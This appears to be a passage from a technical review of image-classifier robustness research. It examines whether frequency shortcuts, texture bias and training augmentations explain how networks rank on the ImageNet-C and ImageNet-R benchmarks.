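Masking out all but a few scattered frequencies turns almost any photograph into a pattern of overlapping waves. Such a pattern may look like a mesh to a network, whatever the photograph showed. A true positive rate of 94% for masked window screens would then reflect the mask more than the photographs.

False positive rates would expose this, and the 2023 experiments include an example. For the ResNet-18 trained with stylised images, the Siamese cat map gave a true positive rate of 98% on ImageNet-10, but the network also answered "Siamese cat" for 55% of the masked images from other classes. On ImageNet-SCT, the true positive rate for tabby cats was 93% and the false positive rate was 74%. Because the network labelled most masked images from other classes as cats, the high true positive rates are weak evidence that it recognised the cats. Wang and colleagues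 took the high false positive rate as evidence of a shortcut, which is reasonable, since a network that labels a filtered truck as a cat must be responding to very little. But the same figures also show that the masks can supply much of what the network responds to.

The 2025 results on ImageNet-SCT leave the same question open because they don't include the numbers needed to answer it. ResNet-18 recognised 27% of the complete tabby cat images and 89% of the masked ones. For tree frogs, the figures were 40% and 87%. Either the deleted frequencies were misleading the network in these drawings and toys, or the masks themselves made it more likely to choose the right answer.

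With the map for trailer trucks, ResNet-50 recognised only 8% of the masked trailer trucks in ImageNet-10 but 70% of the masked fire trucks in ImageNet-SCT. The map is hard to interpret as a shortcut learned from photographs of trailer trucks, because it fails on those photographs and succeeds on cartoons and toys of a related class.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) provides independent evidence that wave patterns can change the predictions of convolutional networks. Tsuzuku and Sato added the same single wave to every image. This altered about 40% of the predictions of various networks when the maximum change was 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and about 70% when it was 20. They added waves instead of removing them, so their experiment doesn't reproduce the effect of a mask, but the results make it more plausible that a network could respond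 to the regular patterns that heavy filtering leaves behind.

### The result depends on how much the mask keeps

The search produces a usable map after every stage, and Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with maps from earlier stages, which keep more of the spectrum. The number of ResNet-50's shortcut classes rises steeply:

| Share of the spectrum kept | Classes at t = 0.1 | Classes at t = 0.5 |
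|---|---|---|
| About 22% (stage 3) | 997 | 782 |
| About 13% (stage 4) | 976 | 457 |
| About 8% (stage 5) | 809 | 174 |
| About 5% (stage 6) | 421 | 33 |

With the 22% maps and low thresholds, the networks did slightly better on shortcut classes than on the others, even on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. With the three larger map sizes, they generally did about equally well on both groups of classes on ImageNet-R. They did clearly worse on shortcut classes in renditions only with the smallest maps.

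Wang and colleagues explain the results from the 22% maps well. The filtered images look almost like the originals, so nearly every class qualifies as a shortcut class, and the few that don't are ones the network classifies poorly in any form. The researchers add that shortcut classes still lose more accuracy between photographs and renditions than the other classes do. But classes with higher accuracy on photographs can lose more, so a larger drop is weaker evidence of harm than lower accuracy on renditions. The results from the 8% maps are harder to dismiss, because by t = 0.5 those maps select only 174 of ResNet-50's classes. If the harm on ImageNet-R applied generally to classes that a few frequencies can identify, some of it should remain when the maps keep 8% of the spectrum instead of 5%.

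### CCT and ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues make only one comparison between models, CCT and ResNet-50. The two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 80.57% and 80.1%, and on ImageNet-V2, at 74.81% and 74.17%. On ImageNet-C, CCT scores 57.73% and ResNet-50 48.85%. CCT also has far more shortcut classes, 781 against 421 at the lowest threshold. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency shortcuts help under corruption as long as they don't prevent a network from learning other features. In support, they note that CCT classified complete images more accurately than masked ones in its strongest shortcut classes, while the other networks did not in theirs.

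This comparison covers only one pair of networks, which differ in architecture and training as well as in shortcuts. A nine-point gap on ImageNet-C is not unusual for networks with similar clean accuracy. Among the 48 versions of ResNet-50 compared earlier, the most robust scored 18 points higher than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C and slightly lower on clean photographs.

CCT's 781 shortcut classes could be a result of its robustness rather than the reason for it. A network that copes well with damaged images will recognise more classes from 5% of their frequencies, so the search will count more shortcut classes. The comparison also doesn't establish how the models rank on the two test sets, because Wang and colleagues give no matching pair of overall accuracies for ImageNet-R.

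### Training against frequency shortcuts

Changing how much a network relies on a shortcut and then retesting it would give better evidence than comparing classes. Two groups have tried this on smaller datasets.

In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) used dominant frequency maps to alter training images. They computed a map for each CIFAR-10 class, then reduced a random share of the training images to the frequencies in the map of a class other than their own. A picture of a truck might keep only the frequencies that had identified cats. Those frequencies no longer indicate a cat, so the network has to use others.

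Altering half of the training images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, from 77.5% to 81.4%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%. The corruption error fell by 22% for noise but by only 5% for blur. If the network's accuracy on corrupted images had depended on frequency shortcuts, training against them should have lowered it. But the experiment did not measure whether the network relied less on shortcuts, and training on heavily filtered images may simply have made it better at classifying corrupted ones.

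*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did measure reliance on frequency shortcuts. It combined two augmentations. One changes the strength of low frequencies in whichever direction makes the image harder for the network, and the other deletes the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. On masked ImageNet-10 images, the combination lowered a ResNet-18's average true positive rate from 28.6% to 21.2% and its false positive rate from 4.1% to 3.0%. Either augmentation alone raised the false positive rate. The paper suggests that a network kept from using one part of the spectrum may learn shortcuts in another.

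With both augmentations, the networks' accuracy also rose from 54.1% to 78.3% on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and from 46.1% to 67.9% on PACS. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and networks are trained on one style and tested on the other three. So the networks with weaker frequency shortcuts scored higher on both corruptions and renditions.

These experiments are evidence against a simple rule that corruption tests favour networks with frequency shortcuts. They don't settle whether ImageNet-C does, because ten classes of small pictures offer different shortcuts from 1,000 classes of large ones. The gains may also have little to do with shortcuts. In He and colleagues' comparison, AugMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 75.3%, almost as much as their own method did, while its false positive rate rose slightly. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how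 reliable the shortcut measure is.

### Shortcuts at low frequencies

Texture is the shortcut most often suspected because searches on ImageNet mostly found textures. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead found low-frequency shortcuts in tasks where texture is the right cue, such as identifying tissue types on microscope slides, fabrics, and ground surfaces like grass or leaves. In these images, the fine pattern identifies the class, while the lowest frequencies mainly reflect shading, background and camera effects.

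They removed the lowest frequencies from the training and test images, a few at a time, and trained a new ResNet-50 at each step. Accuracy rose by up to 10%, and on the tissue slides it went from 84% to 88%. The networks had evidently been relying on coarse features even though the fine ones were more informative. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%.

Their definition of a shortcut is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues used for the ImageNet counts. They count a few low frequencies as a shortcut only if a network depends heavily on them and training without them improves its accuracy on familiar images. The mesh of a window screen meets Wang and colleagues' definition because it is sufficient for recognition, but it would not meet the narrower one, since it is not a low frequency and nobody has shown that a network would do better without it.

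Şirin and colleagues then applied corruption types from ImageNet-C at the lowest severity. Fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks by as much as 70%. Gaussian blur, which removes high frequencies, barely affected them. Training without the lowest frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%, but under blur it sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

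The improvement in fog probably overstates the role of the shortcut, because the experimenters filtered the test images after adding the fog and so removed part of the fog along with the low frequencies. The results from the ordinary networks don't have this problem, since their test images weren't filtered. In those results, the same shortcut does great harm under one corruption and almost none under another.

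ImageNet-C contains both kinds of corruption. A network that relies on shading should do well on its four blurs and badly on fog, while one that relies on a fine mesh should do worst on the blurs. The two networks could still have the same average score.

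## What happens to both scores when training weakens texture reliance

A more direct test than comparing classes is to train a network to rely less on texture and see how its two scores change. Researchers disagree about what should happen. If ImageNet-C rewards texture shortcuts and ImageNet-R penalises them, the ImageNet-C score should fall and the ImageNet-R score should rise. Geirhos and colleagues expected networks that use shape to be more robust in general, in which case both scores should rise. Since both views predict a gain on ImageNet-R, only the ImageNet-C result can distinguish them.

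### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet alone and another on a mixture of repainted and ordinary photographs. They then fine-tuned the second network on ordinary photographs alone. Gavrikov and Keuper tested the three resulting versions on both benchmarks. The table also includes three networks trained on images with conflicting cues, discussed below.

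| Training | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% |
| Stylised only | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Stylised and ordinary | 74.6% | 46.9% | 41.6% |
| Stylised and ordinary, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 43.6% | 38.9% |
| Conflicting cues, shape labels | 76.2% | 47.6% | 40.6% |
| Conflicting cues, texture labels | 75.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Conflicting cues, both labels | 76.9% | 48.3% | 40.8% |

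Training only on stylised images lowers the ImageNet-C score by 1.4 points, raises the ImageNet-R score by 4.0 points, and raises shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81. But this network never trained on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy on them is 16 points lower. Because ImageNet-C consists of damaged photographs, we would expect such a network to do much worse on it. Two adversarially trained networks in the same study classify 63% and 64% of clean photographs correctly but only about 34% of ImageNet-C images, compared with 39.8% for the stylised network. The small drop on ImageNet-C therefore probably comes from the lack of ordinary photographs in training, not from the loss of a useful texture cue.

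Adding the photographs back supports this explanation. The network trained on both kinds of image beats the ordinary one by 5.8 points on ImageNet-C and 5.4 on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same gain on ImageNet-R in a separate test, where style transfer lowered the error from 63.9% to 58.5%. Adding speckle noise to the training images, which leaves the underlying texture in place, lowered the error only to 62.1%.

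The gain on ImageNet-R may not come entirely from weaker texture reliance. *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2024) reports results for networks trained on 128 ImageNet classes. Stylised training raised accuracy on the matching ImageNet-R pictures from 28.9% to 38.4% and lowered the mean corruption error from 79.2% to 63.0%. Qiu, Kan and colleagues call the comparison slightly unfair, because the paintings that supply the styles resemble some of the renditions in the test. A network may do better on a painted lion partly because it has trained on painted-looking animals. Testing on ImageNet-R after training with styles taken from other photographs instead of paintings could separate the two explanations.

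### The same pictures with different labels

A training method that Li and colleagues designed in 2021 gives a cleaner comparison, because its networks learn from the same pictures, in which shape and texture conflict, and only the labels differ. One network's labels follow shape, another's follow texture, and a third's are split between the two.

The network with texture labels scores 5.8 points lower than the network with shape labels on ImageNet-C and 3.9 points lower on ImageNet-R. This is evidence against ImageNet-C rewarding texture reliance, since a benchmark that did should favour the network with texture labels. However, the texture labels hardly changed the network's behaviour, which weakens the comparison. ImageNet training had probably already taught it most of the texture it could use. Its shape bias is 0.20, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary network, and it scores within a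 point of the ordinary network on both benchmarks.

The shape labels raised shape bias only to 0.28, although the gains were clear. The network with divided labels did at least as well on both benchmarks, even though its labels also rewarded texture. This suggests that the gains come from learning to use shape in addition to texture, not from giving texture up.

### Adversarial training

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R scores move in opposite directions most clearly under adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper's collection includes a series of ResNet-50s whose training differed only in the limit on how much the attacker could change any pixel value.

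| Budget | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 75.8% | 40.9% | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7% | 40.1% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9% | 33.7% | 38.9% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% |

With each increase in the budget, shape bias rises and ImageNet-C accuracy falls. ImageNet-R accuracy rises by 5.2 points up to a budget of 1, then declines. At a budget of 8, the network has the highest shape bias in the series and the lowest scores on both benchmarks.

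Much of the fall on ImageNet-C follows from the fall on clean photographs. The network trained without an attacker gets 40.9% of ImageNet-C images and 75.8% of clean photographs right, a ratio of 54%, and the ratios for the other five networks are between 53% and 54%. The ratio only roughly adjusts for clean accuracy, because a weaker network mostly recognises the easier photographs, which should also be easier to recognise when damaged.

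Chen and colleagues dealt with that problem by testing pairs of networks only on photographs that both had classified correctly. Adversarial training raised the share of shape answers from 22% to 70% for ResNet-50 and by similar amounts for two older networks. Its effect on ImageNet-C varied:

| Network | ImageNet-C, ordinary training | ImageNet-C, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 35% | 45% |
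| GoogLeNet | 58% | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 57% | 49% |

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on corrupted images even when both networks recognise the clean ones. However, AlexNet gained ten points while its shape answers rose from 26% to 65%, which should not happen if ImageNet-C simply rewards texture reliance. Low contrast may also explain the losses, since Gavrikov and Keuper note that adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images, and ImageNet-C includes both fog and reduced contrast.

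The gain on ImageNet-R isn't easy to attribute to texture either. At a budget of 1, accuracy rises by 5.2 points on ImageNet-R but by only 1.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, where natural texture is even scarcer. Adversarial training did help ResNet-50 with pictures without texture in Chen and colleagues' tests, raising accuracy from 17% to 54% on black-and-white pictures and from 4% to 22% on silhouettes. Those pictures have large solid areas, whereas sketches consist of thin lines. A network that has learned to ignore small pixel changes may also miss faint pencil lines, which would explain the small gain on sketches.

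### Why one adversarially trained network did worse on renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an attack budget of 4. Its error on ImageNet-R was 68.6%, worse than the ordinary network's 63.9%. The network trained with the same budget in Gavrikov and Keuper's series has an error of 61.1%, so the size of the budget does not explain why the two results conflict.

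A better explanation may be that adversarial training reduced accuracy in general. It raised the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes by 17.2 points but narrowed the gap between photographs and renditions by only 12.5, so the error on renditions rose by 4.7 points.

The same two effects can account for the rise and fall of ImageNet-R accuracy in the other series. A small budget narrows the gap with little loss of general accuracy, while a large one loses more general accuracy than it recovers by narrowing the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained with Wong, Rice and Kolter's fast method of adversarial training, which may have reduced general accuracy more than the slower training did. The two studies measured accuracy on photographs over different sets of classes, so their results can't confirm this directly.

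### More shape without more robustness

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) set out to test whether shape bias itself causes robustness. Stylised training makes texture uninformative but also makes the training images more varied, so they looked for a way to strengthen shape bias without adding that variety.

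They solved this by training on edge maps, which keep a photograph's contours and remove its texture. Another network draws each map as white outlines on black. They used 20 ImageNet classes and trained a ResNet-18 first on the altered images alone, then on altered images and ordinary photographs together. They also randomised the average and spread of the network's internal signals for ordinary photographs, which makes style a less reliable cue. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so general ability can't explain differences between them.

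They then counted shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict pictures and averaged accuracy over the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
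| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of answers based on shape, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The network trained on the blended images was the most robust, yet it gave fewer shape-based answers than any other network trained on altered images. Borrowing styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it is a strong and varied augmentation that still resembles real photographs, and that the extra shape bias is a by-product.

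Whether edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylised photographs depends on the measure. Shape bias is usually calculated as the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. By that measure, the network trained on stylised photographs scores 94% and the one trained on edge maps 75%. The stylised network gives fewer shape answers than the edge-map network, but its ratio is higher because it gives almost no texture answers. The main result holds by this measure too, because training on edge maps raised the ratio from 22% to 75% without improving robustness.

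They repeated the comparison with a different form of normalisation in ResNet-18 and with three other architectures. In all five cases, including the original experiment, edge maps increased shape answers and lowered accuracy on corrupted images, by between 0.5 and 7.0 points. On 200 classes, the network trained on edge maps and then stylised photographs gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs alone (337 against 273 out of 880), but was less accurate on corrupted images (47.7% against 52.4%).

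We would expect these losses if ImageNet-C rewards texture. However, the network trained on stylised photographs gave only two texture answers and gained 13 points, so weakening texture reliance does not have to reduce the score. Edge maps look so unlike photographs that training on them may interfere with other useful features. Mummadi and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-R, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the edge-trained networks would have gained there.

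### Which corruptions favour texture

An average over 15 corruptions can hide opposite effects, so Qiu and colleagues examined each corruption separately. Half of their 128 classes are animals and half are man-made objects, because texture tends to identify animals and shape tends to identify man-made objects.

The experimenters first trained networks on either shape or texture alone. The shape networks received only edge maps or maps of detail that does not repeat, and the texture networks received only photographs cut into small squares and shuffled. Both kinds averaged 70% accuracy on clean test images. When the experimenters corrupted the images before extracting the cues, accuracy fell to 28% with shape and 23% with texture. Dividing by 70 gives rough survival rates for the toy model, 0.40 for shape and 0.33 for texture. Texture survives slightly worse, so under that model relying on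 it more should not help.

Both rates are about 0.35 for animals, but for artefacts the shape rate is 0.46 and the texture rate is 0.31. The rates also depend on how each cue is extracted. An edge detector can mark noise as contours, and a shuffled square can still contain a whole ear, so neither method isolates its cue perfectly.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two networks on ordinary photographs mixed with altered ones. The altered images, used half the time, were edge maps or detail maps for the shape-trained network and shuffled squares for the texture-trained network. The table gives each network's average result for each family of corruption and lists elastic distortion separately.

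| Corruptions | Shape-trained | Texture-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3) | 30.0% | 20.1% |
| Blur (4) | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| Weather (4) | 54.8% | 44.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |
| Other digital (3) | 55.5% | 50.4% |

The shape-trained network does better overall across the 15 corruptions, by more than four points. The texture-trained network does better on elastic distortion, as we would expect because that corruption mainly bends outlines, and on all four blurs, though by only 0.3 points on defocus blur.

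Qiu and colleagues explain the surprising result for blur by arguing that blurring changes shape more than texture, but Burgert and colleagues measured the opposite for a moderate Gaussian blur. A simpler explanation is that the shape-trained network was trained on sharp edges, which blurring destroys. Qiu and colleagues also point out that the corrupted images may be closer to the texture-trained network's training images. Even so, they found the same advantage on blurs and elastic distortion when they repeated the experiment with AugMix, restricting it either to operations that change position or to operations that change colour.

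They also built a network with three output branches, one trained to favour shape, one to favour texture and one to use both. Another component sets the weight of each branch for every image. It gave the texture branch the most weight on blurred images (0.453 on average) and the shape branch the most on pixelated ones (0.503). The network had a mean corruption error of 57.4% and an ImageNet-R accuracy of 38.2%, compared with 60.7% and 36.6% for the same network with three identical branches. A network that can adjust its use of shape and texture for each image can therefore improve on both benchmarks.

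### Retraining part of a network

A network that relies on texture may still contain useful information about shape. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took advantage of this by keeping a trained network's features and retraining only the final layer, which determines how much each feature counts toward each label.

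The first experiment used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds got just 38.4% right on the worst combination of bird and background. On plain grey backgrounds, the same network got at least 94% right for both types of bird. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Retraining the last layer on a small set of images in which the background didn't predict the type of bird corrected much of the problem.

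Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet networks, using stylised images to reduce their reliance on texture. This took minutes on a single graphics card and made the networks more robust to some unfamiliar images. Since the features stayed the same, at least part of an ordinary network's texture reliance must come from how the last layer weights them.

Mummadi and colleagues got a similar result by adjusting only the settings that rescale and shift a network's internal signals. Tuning these on stylised images raised an ordinary network's shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Tuning them on blurred images raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. The second result shows that the network already had features that work on blurred images but gave them too little weight. It isn't a fair test of robustness, because tuning and testing used the same corruption.

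### Texture reliance can return

In the first table, the network trained on stylised and ordinary images loses about half its gains on both benchmarks after a final round of training on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy at sorting stylised pictures into 16 broad categories falls from 91% to 45%.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this reversal under closer control in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a faint texture over CIFAR-10 images and varied p, the probability that the texture matched the image's class. Because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, the texture gives no information about the label at p = 0.10 and fully identifies it at p = 1.

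Two small networks were trained at different values of p and then tested on pictures whose texture came from a different class than the object. At p = 0.10, the networks named the object in 30.5% of these pictures and the texture in 6.8%. At p = 0.75, they named the object in 8.8% and the texture in 74.7%. When the training pictures were degraded but their texture still fully predicted the label, the networks named the object in none of the test pictures. Their reliance on texture depended on how well it predicted the label in training, not on how clear the pictures were.

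The benefit of early training did not last. The networks that had started at p = 0.10 named the texture in 6.8% of the conflicting pictures. After one pass of training on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the class, they named it in 82.7%, and after 48 passes they always named it. Park and colleagues conclude that a texture cue has to stay unreliable throughout training. Their overlays are artificial and predict the class better than most natural textures do, so ordinary fine-tuning should erase less of the benefit, as the stylised network's partial loss suggests. Park and colleagues did not test their networks on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R.

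### Shape bias and the two scores across many networks

If weaker texture reliance moved the two scores in opposite directions, shape bias should correlate positively with ImageNet-R accuracy and negatively with ImageNet-C accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper looked for such patterns across their 48 ResNet-50s. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet, but not significantly with accuracy on corrupted and unusually difficult photographs. The correlation with the three-dataset average may overstate the link with ImageNet-R, because networks trained on stylised images have an obvious advantage on Stylized-ImageNet.

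Among the 12 networks trained with augmentations, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy is 0.60 on ImageNet-C and 0.58 on ImageNet-R. Twelve networks are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the two scores move in opposite directions as shape bias increases. Strong augmentation may simply raise shape bias and both scores together, as Mummadi and colleagues' results suggest.

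High shape bias isn't necessary for a good score on ImageNet-R either. Six of the networks trained with modern recipes have shape biases between 0.17 and 0.19, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.21. They score 41% to 43% on ImageNet-R, where the ordinary network scores 36%, and 50% to 52% on ImageNet-C, where it scores 41%. These networks may still rely more on texture than shape when the two conflict but perform better when texture is missing, as Burgert and colleagues' modern ResNet-50 did.

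One larger comparison, *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024), does report opposite trends. It covers ResNet-50s trained on 100 ImageNet classes, each with one of 39 augmentations. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, and fell on noise, blur and similar damage. These tests resemble ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C only loosely. The style group also includes the cue-conflict pictures used to measure shape bias, so part of the upward trend comes from the measurement itself. One augmentation, shifting the training pictures sideways, avoided the trade-off, raising accuracy from 28.9% to 33.2% on the style group and from 43.0% to 46.8% on the noise group.

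### Which predictions held

Weakening texture reliance usually raised ImageNet-R accuracy, as both views predicted. The exceptions were adversarially trained networks that had become much worse at recognising ordinary photographs. The gains don't prove that weaker texture reliance caused them, since stylised training also shows a network painted-looking objects, and adversarial training helps surprisingly little with sketches.

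The prediction that ImageNet-C accuracy would fall mostly failed. Accuracy rose with training on stylised images combined with photographs, and with shape labels. It fell under adversarial training and stylised-only training, but those networks also became worse at classifying clean photographs. The edge-map experiment is the best remaining evidence that ImageNet-C rewards texture, because clean accuracy stayed the same, but the drop in ImageNet-C accuracy was small and stylised photographs reversed it. The experiment also counts against the idea that relying more on shape is enough to make a network robust to corruption. Texture reliance can therefore explain part of why networks do badly on ImageNet-R, but the evidence gives little reason to think that it helps them on ImageNet-C as a whole.

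## Training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

A network can also score higher on ImageNet-C, without using a shortcut, because its training images happened to look like the test images. The usual cause is augmentation, since some ways of altering training photographs produce images much like ImageNet-C's corrupted ones. The gain may not carry over to ImageNet-R, so it can change how the two benchmarks rank networks.

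### Why noise training harms accuracy in fog

Training on noisy photographs helps a network with noise but makes it worse in fog. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this by the spatial frequencies that each corruption disturbs. They subtracted each clean photograph from its corrupted copy and measured how much of the difference lies in high frequencies:

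high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

X is the clean photograph, C(X) is the corrupted copy, and H is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared pixel values. They averaged this share over all photographs and severities in CIFAR-10-C.

Most of a photograph's content lies in low frequencies. Noise spreads evenly over all frequencies and many blurs remove fine detail, so both are high-frequency corruptions by comparison. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

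On CIFAR-10-C, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 92% and on glass blur from 57% to 80%. It lowered accuracy in fog from 90% to 72% and at reduced contrast from 82% to 57%. Adversarial training showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 83% on shot noise, 80% on glass blur, 73% in fog and 77% at reduced contrast. Yin and colleagues argue that both methods make a network ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones, which fog disturbs.

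Two further tests support them. When they added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. They also trained a network without noise, instead filtering the high frequencies out of its input. This network also did better than the ordinary one on noise and blur, and worse on fog and low contrast.

The adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C than the ordinary network (81% against 77%), but it also had a higher mean corruption error (108 against 100). This happened because mean corruption error gives extra weight to corruptions on which the ordinary network makes few errors, such as fog.

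### Rankings within ImageNet-C

Yin and colleagues also tested five ResNet-50s on 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions: the ordinary network, the noise-trained network, one whose input lacked high frequencies, one whose input lacked low frequencies, and one trained with AutoAugment. AutoAugment is a mixture of image edits that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean photographs. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits because ImageNet-C includes both as corruptions.

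| Network | Average of 12 | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9% | 44.9% | 41.9% | 57.2% | 44.5% |
| Trained with Gaussian noise | 57.4% | 69.6% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| High frequencies removed | 52.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% | 40.3% | 34.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 47.9% | 39.8% | 34.6% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| AutoAugment | 58.8% | 58.0% | 50.7% | 65.3% | 56.6% |

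Of the five networks, the one without high frequencies ranks first on glass blur and last on fog, while the one without low frequencies ranks last on glass blur and second on fog. Across all five, the Spearman correlation between glass blur and fog is −0.7, so two corruptions from the same benchmark produce roughly opposite rankings.

The noise-trained network beats the ordinary one by an average of 6.5 points across 12 corruptions, three of which are noise. On the other nine, the two networks average 53.7% and 53.5%, so almost all of the lead comes from the noise corruptions, which resemble the images the noise-trained network was trained on.

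### A reversal between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R

The same effect can make ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R rank classifiers differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced ImageNet-R, trained one ResNet-50 with speckle noise and another with style transfer. The speckle-noise network did slightly better on ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 68.3% against 69.3%, but its error on ImageNet-R was 3.6 percentage points higher than the style-transfer network's.

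The speckle network leads on ImageNet-C because of the three noise corruptions, which closely resemble the speckle noise it was trained on. Its average corruption error on those three is 51%, compared with 67% for the style-transfer network. On the other 12 corruptions, the speckle network averages 72.8% and the style-transfer network 69.9%, so the style-transfer network would lead on both benchmarks if the noise corruptions were left out. Style transfer may do better on ImageNet-R because it reduces reliance on texture, but texture isn't needed to explain the speckle network's lead on ImageNet-C.

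### Matching frequencies is not enough

Training on noise that disturbs the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always help against that corruption. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise that had the frequencies of fog, accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because photographs carry so much of their content in the low frequencies. So although their frequency measure predicts the effects of noise training well, it doesn't predict in general which augmentation will help with which corruption.

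### Measuring resemblance

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared augmentations with corruptions by their effect on a trained network. They began with motion blur on CIFAR-10. None of their augmentations included blur, but several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look like a blurred picture. Networks trained on overlaid copies of shifted or otherwise moved pictures did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

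Their measure starts with the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, which turns each image x into a list of numbers, g(x). The effect of an alteration t is the average change it makes to those numbers:

f(t) = average over x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

They drew 100,000 random alterations from an augmentation method and took the one whose effect came closest to the average effect of the corruption:

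distance = smallest ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over all sampled alterations a

where c stands for random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance. They used the closest alteration instead of the average one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

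They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so augmentations closer to a corruption usually went with fewer errors on it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because photographs already vary so much in brightness.

Variety may explain part of this correlation. A method with more edits produces more kinds of image, so its closest example tends to be nearer to any corruption, and variety may also help for other reasons. But single edits had specific effects. Adding solarisation, which inserts bright pixels as impulse noise does, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur. Adding sideways shifts greatly reduced the distance to motion blur, with little effect on the distance to impulse noise.

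### Close relatives in training and testing

Researchers usually remove the test corruptions from their augmentations, but similar ones can remain. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 94%, close to the accuracy on clean images, because the training images included defocus blur and other blurs. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

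The same problem affects the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning. Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the standard 15 to test whether robustness generalises. *BIRD* (2025) still uses them for that test, after training networks on the standard 15 and transferring their robustness to other networks. Two of the four are speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which resemble the noise and blur corruptions in the standard 15, so good results on the four don't show that the networks would be robust to an unrelated corruption.

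### ImageNet-C̄

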